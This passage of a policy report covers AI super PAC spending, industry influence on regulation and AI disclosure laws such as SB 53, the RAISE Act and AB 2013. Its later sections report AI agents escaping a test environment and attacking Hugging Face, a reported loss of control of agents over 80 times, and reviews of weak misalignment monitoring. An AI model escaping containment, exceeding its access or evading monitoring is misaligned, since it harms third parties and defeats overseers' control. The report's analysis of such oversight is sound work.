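The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42 percent of it on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him.

Published totals for spending on the race differ. Sledge reports $21.3 million for the two networks together. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or roughly $23 million in total. The tracker lists $8.2 million against him, which is close to Stan's figure, so nearly all of the difference lies in Public First's spending. Sledge's total implies that Public First spent about $13 million. The reporters may have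 included different committees, or one may have used later filings.

On either total, the network that wanted stricter regulation far outspent its opponent, but its candidate, Bores, came second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the winner did not oppose regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

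The $8 million could still deter other legislators from proposing AI bills, an effect that contribution records would not show.

### Safe seats and the November results

After the primaries, both networks became more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Across the primaries and the general election, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

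Leading the Future spent heavily on only one such race. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans whom either network supported also lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the cycle, according to the tracker. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

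Altman may have been too pessimistic about the safe seats. Candidates who were certain to win will be in Congress in January and may remember who helped them. In the field experiment, congressional offices offered meetings with more senior officials to people described as donors, which suggests that such help can bring access. Researchers won't know what the spending achieved until they see what the winners do in office.

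### What turned voters against AI money

Voters' distrust of AI did not depend on campaign records. On election day they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, where no candidate's donors were at issue. An earlier Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building a data center in their area. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centers and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI.

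The records had the narrower effect of helping to connect the industry to particular candidates. The advertisements themselves rarely showed this connection. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and highlighted several that never mentioned AI. Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Both groups were spending money from Leading the Future. Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that supported or criticised President Trump depending on the audience.

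A viewer who saw only that Think Big or Jobs and Democracy had paid for an advertisement would have had little reason to suspect that an AI company was involved. Reporters could make the connection with FEC data, and most of the figures in this section come from their work. Because the coverage relied heavily on FEC filings, its effects are hard to separate from those of disclosure.

The networks also publicised themselves. Leading the Future's leaders promised to help candidates who shared their views, and a strategy of rewards and punishments works only if politicians know about it. Reporters would probably have covered the network without any filings, but with much less detail about who gave what.

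A poll for Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher AI regulation, offers some evidence that ties to AI super PACs hurt candidates. About three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance had an interest in the result, and people often overstate how much one fact would sway them. The poll also does not show how many voters knew which candidates had received such help.

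The most plausible explanation is that distrust came first and the filings helped reporters and rivals turn that distrust against candidates. Party could instead explain the November losses, since the losing candidates were mostly Republicans, whichever network had supported them. A fair test would compare races in which voters heard about the money with similar races in which they did not.

The move to safe seats is a clearer case of donors changing their behaviour, though the explanations for it come from outside observers and rivals. If bad publicity caused it, Leading the Future acted much like the companies with poor reputations that shifted from PAC contributions to lobbying. A spokesperson for Public First, an opponent of Leading the Future, claimed that the group "is going dark". Build American AI would make such a move possible and hard for the public to see.

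### Influence without a filing

Many experts think other kinds of influence matter more than campaign money. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 about the methods the industry used to influence American policy. The interviewees were AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

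| Method of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information about AI systems | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Setting the agenda means shaping which problems officials consider and which solutions seem reasonable. A company might argue that regulation would let China win, run a workshop on which AI risks deserve attention, or publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators later use as a model. Most of this would not appear in lobbying reports. Some of it may be useful, since officials often need technical help.

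The low score for donations is probably out of date, because the interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future launched. One expert who did not rank donations highly still expected them to become important.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. Most of the experts did not think general-purpose AI policy in the United States had yet been captured. They worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. But companies may also support regulation out of self-interest. A former congressional staffer said large companies might want their existing practices written into law so that competitors had to match them.

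*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, takes a broader view of capture than Wei and colleagues do. It lists 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles published around major AI policy events. Disregarding existing laws was among the most common mechanisms. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, breaking a copyright law is not capture unless the company's influence also produced a harmful policy.

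The study does not measure how much capture takes place. Its results depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles they collected themselves but in only 3 percent of the 75 they drew from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Labeling the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. The list of mechanisms is a useful guide to what to look for, and many of them would never appear in a lobbying report.

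*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of a theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical evidence. The study used 2,664 public comments to federal agencies about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did.

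These numbers make it less likely that companies win by filling the public record with studies. But Tran and colleagues counted citations and did not measure their quality or their effect on the final rules. Trade associations representing many of the same businesses cited more government and legal sources than the businesses did. Companies may also save their best evidence for private meetings, where it is harder for others to see and answer than in a public comment.

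Better reporting could close some of these gaps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules to make political money easier to trace, and tighter enforcement of the requirement that super PACs stay independent of candidates. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms, counting donors on both sides. But it also argues that "a more fundamental change is needed", namely an end to the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending. Congress cannot make that change by ordinary law while *Citizens United* stands, and the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on party spending moved in the opposite direction.

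## Disclosure laws for AI developers and what they have produced

Much of the AI industry's political spending has been about laws that are mostly disclosure rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws make companies report on the dangers of their models rather than on their dealings with politicians, but the reports can be incomplete or go unread, much as lobbying and campaign finance filings can.

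| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for the riskiest, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What is published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of the training content |
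| What goes only to officials | Serious incidents, within 15 days; risks from internal use | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One release under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The company that trained it is then a "frontier developer", and one with $20 billion in annual revenue would also count as a large frontier developer, with extra duties. As training becomes more efficient, a very capable model could fall below the threshold, so a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

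By the day it releases a new model, the company must have a safety framework on its website that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the security of the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The company must also publish a transparency report on the new model that gives basic facts, such as the languages the model supports, and summarises the company's risk assessments.

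SB 53 also requires large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks, which limits their conduct, but each company chooses its own limits. A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. A company that promises independent testing of every model can break the law by skipping a test, but it could probably avoid that risk by promising only to consider testing. A company can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

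Under SB 53, the company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the redactions.

Other information goes only to the state. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It also sends the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. SB 53 exempts these documents from the state's public records law, so the public can't get them through a records request.

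Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue for the company in this example. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a start-up with $50 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

### New York and the European Union

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that the amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's law. The biggest difference may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write further rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's requirements could therefore grow without another legislative vote.

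The EU's AI Act goes further than disclosure. Providers of the riskiest models must test them, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million.

The European public sees only a small part of what AI developers disclose. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, which California covers in a separate law, AB 2013. Most other information goes to the European Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the model, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest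 models, but they publish summaries only where that would help assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

The Commission gained the power to fine these companies only on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market by August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### How California's bill lost its other duties

California's first attempt, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have limited developers' conduct directly. It would have required developers of very large models to hire an independent auditor every year, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress.

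Anthropic instead sent Wiener a list of requested changes. It objected to a planned state agency for frontier models and to the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. In August 2024, Wiener removed the agency and narrowed that power. He said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry, TechCrunch reported. This influence is well documented because the company made its request in writing and the sponsor explained the changes. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

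Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He said it would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, and Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations for his next bill. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the group's approach as "trust, but verify". A California Senate analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sources of the bill.

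Much of the verification disappeared before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The table compares the bills. Details of the 2025 drafts come from a July 2025 Assembly analysis and a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex.

| Duty or threshold | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in earlier drafts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
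| Undergo independent audits every year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | Disclose whether the developer can | No |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | None, but a threshold for training costs | $100 million | $500 million |

Legislators strengthened the bill as well as weakening it, according to the California State Assembly's July analysis. Following the working group's advice, the committee added a requirement to disclose when a model passed a dangerous level of capability. At the same time, it introduced the $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

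*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who was eligible for the bill's whistleblower protections. The signed law's new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains a model and notices a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

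### How much of this was lobbying

Lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). That may well be right, but the evidence is less direct than it is for Anthropic's influence on SB 1047. Companies lobbied against SB 53 and several duties were then removed, but Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. He might have given up the audits to get it even if no company had asked him to.

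One provision resembles a company's request. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's code of practice or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. This provision applies only to incident reports and doesn't mention the EU, so OpenAI got at most a small part of what it had asked for. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it.

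New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Leading the Future spent millions opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who co-wrote the Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

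The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the prohibition on releasing dangerous models. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

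Hochul's role in this is clear from her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The memorandum can't show whether companies persuaded her of this. She may also have wanted to avoid a fight with the federal government. Eight days before she signed, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a single, light national standard. A law that closely matched California's would be harder to attack as one of "50 discordant" state rules, a phrase from the order quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

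### Whether federal law will override the states

Trump's order doesn't repeal any state law by itself. Agencies have to find legal grounds for a challenge and persuade a court. Congress could override the states directly, and members of both chambers have drafted bills to do so, but Congress has not enacted one.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the ban would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", and a federal rule would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic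 risks. Replacing state disclosure rules with federal ones would leave companies with only one regulator to satisfy, but states could not add stricter duties while the ban lasted.

A Senate draft from September would give more in return for overriding state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Either provision would limit companies' conduct more than anything in SB 53 does.

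The White House has preferred a lighter approach. At the end of September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a plan that favoured self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Some of the companies have taken different positions elsewhere. That same month, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements.

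### What companies have published and reported

The most visible result of SB 53 is a set of safety frameworks on company websites. Most of the leading developers had already published such documents voluntarily, as the legislature acknowledged in the text of the law. SB 53 mainly made these documents compulsory and gave the attorney general a way to enforce the promises in them.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's own safety framework required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' wishes. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Companies that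 write their own frameworks also decide how clear the wording is, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

The number of incident reports is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have reported any. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, combined incidents. The summary may not show which company had the most incidents, in which case customers and investors could not use it to compare developers.

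### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI made the attack public, but SB 53 did not require it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites reporting by Politico.

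The definition of a critical safety incident explains how that could happen. It covers only four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

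A break-in at a hosting company doesn't usually injure anyone, and it would have to do about $1 billion of damage to count as a catastrophe. The last kind of event comes closest to what happened in July. But escaping from a test is not necessarily the same as deceiving the developer, and someone would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

The transparency reports would not have helped either, because a developer must produce one only when it makes a model available to others. An experimental model is mostly covered by the safety framework and the summaries of internal risks. Because those summaries are confidential, even a perfect one could have left Hugging Face and the public unaware of the danger.

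OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to frontier models in training or testing. It proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but not obviously an attack on the developer's own systems. OpenAI did, however, separately ask for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

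The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session. In September, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which OpenAI supported. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

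As Xinhua describes them, the laws govern people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. They don't restore the annual audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53, but they would make one easier to impose because the state would already have a list of qualified auditors.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI and the federal inquiries

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it on November 16. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws that the legislature did not write for AI. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public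 nuisance.

The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but section 17200 prohibits any unlawful business practice, so state lawyers can use it to enforce other statutes. Some of the allegations resemble duties in SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of making misleading claims about its safeguards and of failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a developer's safety framework. A general law lets Bonta avoid arguing over whether an attack on one company approaches a catastrophe.

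According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. No disclosure rule had made this figure public. The complaint's opening account doesn't indicate how serious these cases were, and many may have been minor. Even so, the investigation gave the public a rough idea of how often such events happen, almost a year after SB 53 took effect.

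Bonta wants OpenAI to disclose much more. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knows about. CyberScoop reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) that it had asked OpenAI for comment. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right, a company can resist even a subpoena, which makes it hard to be confident in the reports it files unprompted.

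The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using older powers to seek information from AI developers. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. The FTC was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the inquiries rest on the agency's general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, not on a federal AI safety law.

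These cases make public disclosures useful even if ordinary people don't read them. When a company publishes a claim about its safeguards, an investigator can compare it with internal documents and sue if the two don't match. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but also to publish as little as the law allows, since they can't be sued for misleading the public with a claim they never made.

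### Whether companies have become more open

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough measure of AI developers' openness. They score developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, computing power, and how people use the finished model.

| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
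| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The index itself partly caused the rise in 2024. For that edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about their own models, and the companies disclosed information they had not published before. The exercise was voluntary and seems to have worked for a while. A company that cared about its ranking could raise its score by answering a few more questions.

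The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor their models, and included DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Harder questions and more secretive companies would both have lowered the average even if no company had changed its behaviour. But some companies that appeared in both editions dropped sharply, including Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31. Scores in the 2025 edition ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, so companies had some choice about how much to disclose.

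The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect and only four months after the EU's duties began, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the laws' effects. Many of its questions also concern subjects that SB 53 does not cover, such as the sources of training data, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still get a low score.

### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

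A transparency score counts the facts a company publishes but doesn't measure how much the unpublished ones would change a reader's mind. Two reviews of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, give some idea of this effect because Anthropic let METR see material that it kept out of its public reports.

The first, published in October 2026, was METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. Some examples omitted from the public version of Anthropic's report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker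 than the public evidence suggested.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how quickly the company's models were improving. METR used internal data to estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

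That concern is reasonable, and a developer could make a similar case for redactions under SB 53, which allows them for trade secrets and public safety. But readers of the November review have to trust METR's judgment on the most important evidence. In October, a reader who relied on the public report would have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake from the report itself.

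Two reviews of one company can't establish how common such gaps are. Anthropic chose to give METR access, and a company with more to hide might refuse. SB 53 would allow a refusal, because it requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model but doesn't require them to involve any.

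## Which lessons carry over to disclosure by AI developers

A lobbying report describes an attempt to influence the government, whereas a safety report under SB 53 describes a product and its risks. A company could publish excellent safety reports while persuading legislators to drop an audit requirement, and the lobbying would not appear in the reports. Disclosure by AI developers can therefore reduce the industry's influence only indirectly, by making officials less dependent on companies for facts.

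That dependence matters because much lobbying consists of free expert help for short-staffed legislators. For example, an aide might be drafting a bill that would make developers isolate their test systems from the internet. A lobbyist tells her that models almost never escape from tests, and that isolation would delay each new model by three months. If every developer had to report every escape in the same form, the aide could check the first claim herself, and so could a small advocacy group that had never employed anyone from an AI company. She would still need the lobbyist for the second claim, because SB 53 doesn't make companies report how much time or money safety measures take.

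For disclosure to limit an AI developer's influence, someone other than the company has to decide which facts it reports, and legislative aides have to get those facts before the vote and have some way to check them. A company that chooses what to reveal keeps most of its advantage. It can describe the tests its model passed and leave out the ones it failed, or write so vaguely that an aide has to ask the company what the report means, which gives its lobbyist another chance to gain influence by helping her.

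Better safety reports also wouldn't help a senator judge some of the industry's main arguments, such as the claim that regulation would let China overtake the United States. And nobody seems to have tested whether officials who get better information from AI developers rely less on the developers' lobbyists.

### Where developer disclosure is easier, and where it is harder

| Step | Political money | AI developers under SB 53 |
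|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Thousands of lobbyists, companies and committees; some paid advocates stay under a time threshold | A small number of companies; some models stay under a computing threshold |
| Whether reports are complete | Auditors can compare some items with other records | Most of the evidence is on the company's own computers |
| Who reads them | Few voters; some reporters, rival groups and officials | Researchers, watchdog groups, rival developers and regulators |
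| Whether behaviour changes | Companies can move money to less visible channels | Companies can make vaguer promises or keep a model for internal use |
| Whether policy changes | Mixed evidence, mostly about limits rather than disclosure | Too early to tell |

AI disclosures are easier to check because there are few filers. Lobbyists file more than 100,000 reports a year, while a regulator with a few specialists could read every safety framework in full. The readers are also better prepared. The Midas Project, whose job is to check AI companies, needed only one framework and one model release to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Olson's free-rider problem is less serious when a few paid experts can do the reading for everyone.

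AI developers' reports are much harder to check than lobbyists' reports. GAO can compare a lobbyist's list of contributions with the FEC's database, but no outside database records the safety tests a model failed. METR could review nonpublic information behind Anthropic's public report only because Anthropic gave it access.

SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it may not cover some of 2026's most capable models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably fewer, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the threshold.

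More efficient training is enough to explain these numbers, and nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to avoid the law. But a company that wanted to avoid it could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, much as some paid advocates stay just under the 20 percent threshold for lobbyists. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which makes this harder.

Replacing computing power with another single measure might only give developers a different threshold to avoid. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer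 could therefore make the finished model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A law would be harder to avoid if it used several tests and covered any model that met one of them.

### California's training-data law and three fallacies

Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle to disclosure for AI developers than for lobbyists, because AI disclosures, unlike a list of lobbying meetings, could help a rival build a better product. The conflict is sharpest over AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI, including small companies, to publish a summary of their training data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal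 material.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to illustrate three fallacies about disclosure. The first is a "specification gap", in which a law requires companies to disclose different facts from the ones needed to serve its purpose. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained a model on one of her drawings may learn from the summary which source to check and when the company was collecting data. To find out whether the drawing was used, she would need what the paper calls "membership access", which would let her submit it and receive a yes or no. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this access. Checking whether the data represented the public fairly would require a large random sample of it, or all of it.

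She can't settle the question by experimenting with the model either. A model may have trained on a work without reproducing it. Language models can also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in their training data by combining fragments from elsewhere.

The second fallacy is an enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with food labels, a popular model for AI disclosure. Random sampling by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1994 found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA later stopped random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

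AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. The state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Disclosing a dataset could cost a developer far more. If disclosure raised the chance of a $500 million copyright judgment by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $5 million. A developer that considered only money would leave the dataset out and risk the fine. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, so the state may enforce the law to some extent, but more monitoring wouldn't change the developer's incentive much.

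The third fallacy, the impact gap, is to assume that accurate disclosures will change what companies do. Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could absorb a full account of a model's training data. Users also can't switch to a more careful developer if every leading model has trained on much of the internet. And companies can comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States made food companies label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting it was less risky than omitting it. Google's summary for AB 2013 is similarly broad. It covers all of the company's generative AI services and warns that "datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". OpenAI's is also brief and general, while Anthropic's has the most detail of the three.

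The law's wording allows this vagueness, partly because of opponents' influence. They objected that the bill was technically difficult, poorly defined and a threat to trade secrets. Amendments then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", let developers give the amount of data as a range, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

Shen and colleagues make a strong case on specification and enforcement, which they can judge from the text of the law. Their case on impact is weaker because the first summaries had only just appeared when they wrote, so they had to rely on experience with food labels, mortgages and privacy notices. SB 53 is stronger on enforcement than that law, since it names an enforcer and sets much larger penalties. But it also has a gap in specification, because its definition of a critical safety incident seems not to cover the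 attack on Hugging Face.

### The lawsuit over AB 2013

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's training data law. xAI said in its complaint that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law is vague and compels it to speak. California replies that it wants only general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

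In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely than political speech. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28.

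The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, has taken California's side. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. One of its legal fellows said that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about them. But Simpson (2026) warns in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, that the case could still invalidate or weaken transparency laws across the country.

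Disclosure by AI developers avoids one problem that troubled the Supreme Court in the NAACP's case, since a list of datasets doesn't expose anyone's supporters to reprisals. But a requirement to publish a safety framework may be harder to defend than a requirement to publish a data summary, because a framework contains a company's opinions about risk as well as facts about its product. A company could object more strongly if a state told it what to say about risk.

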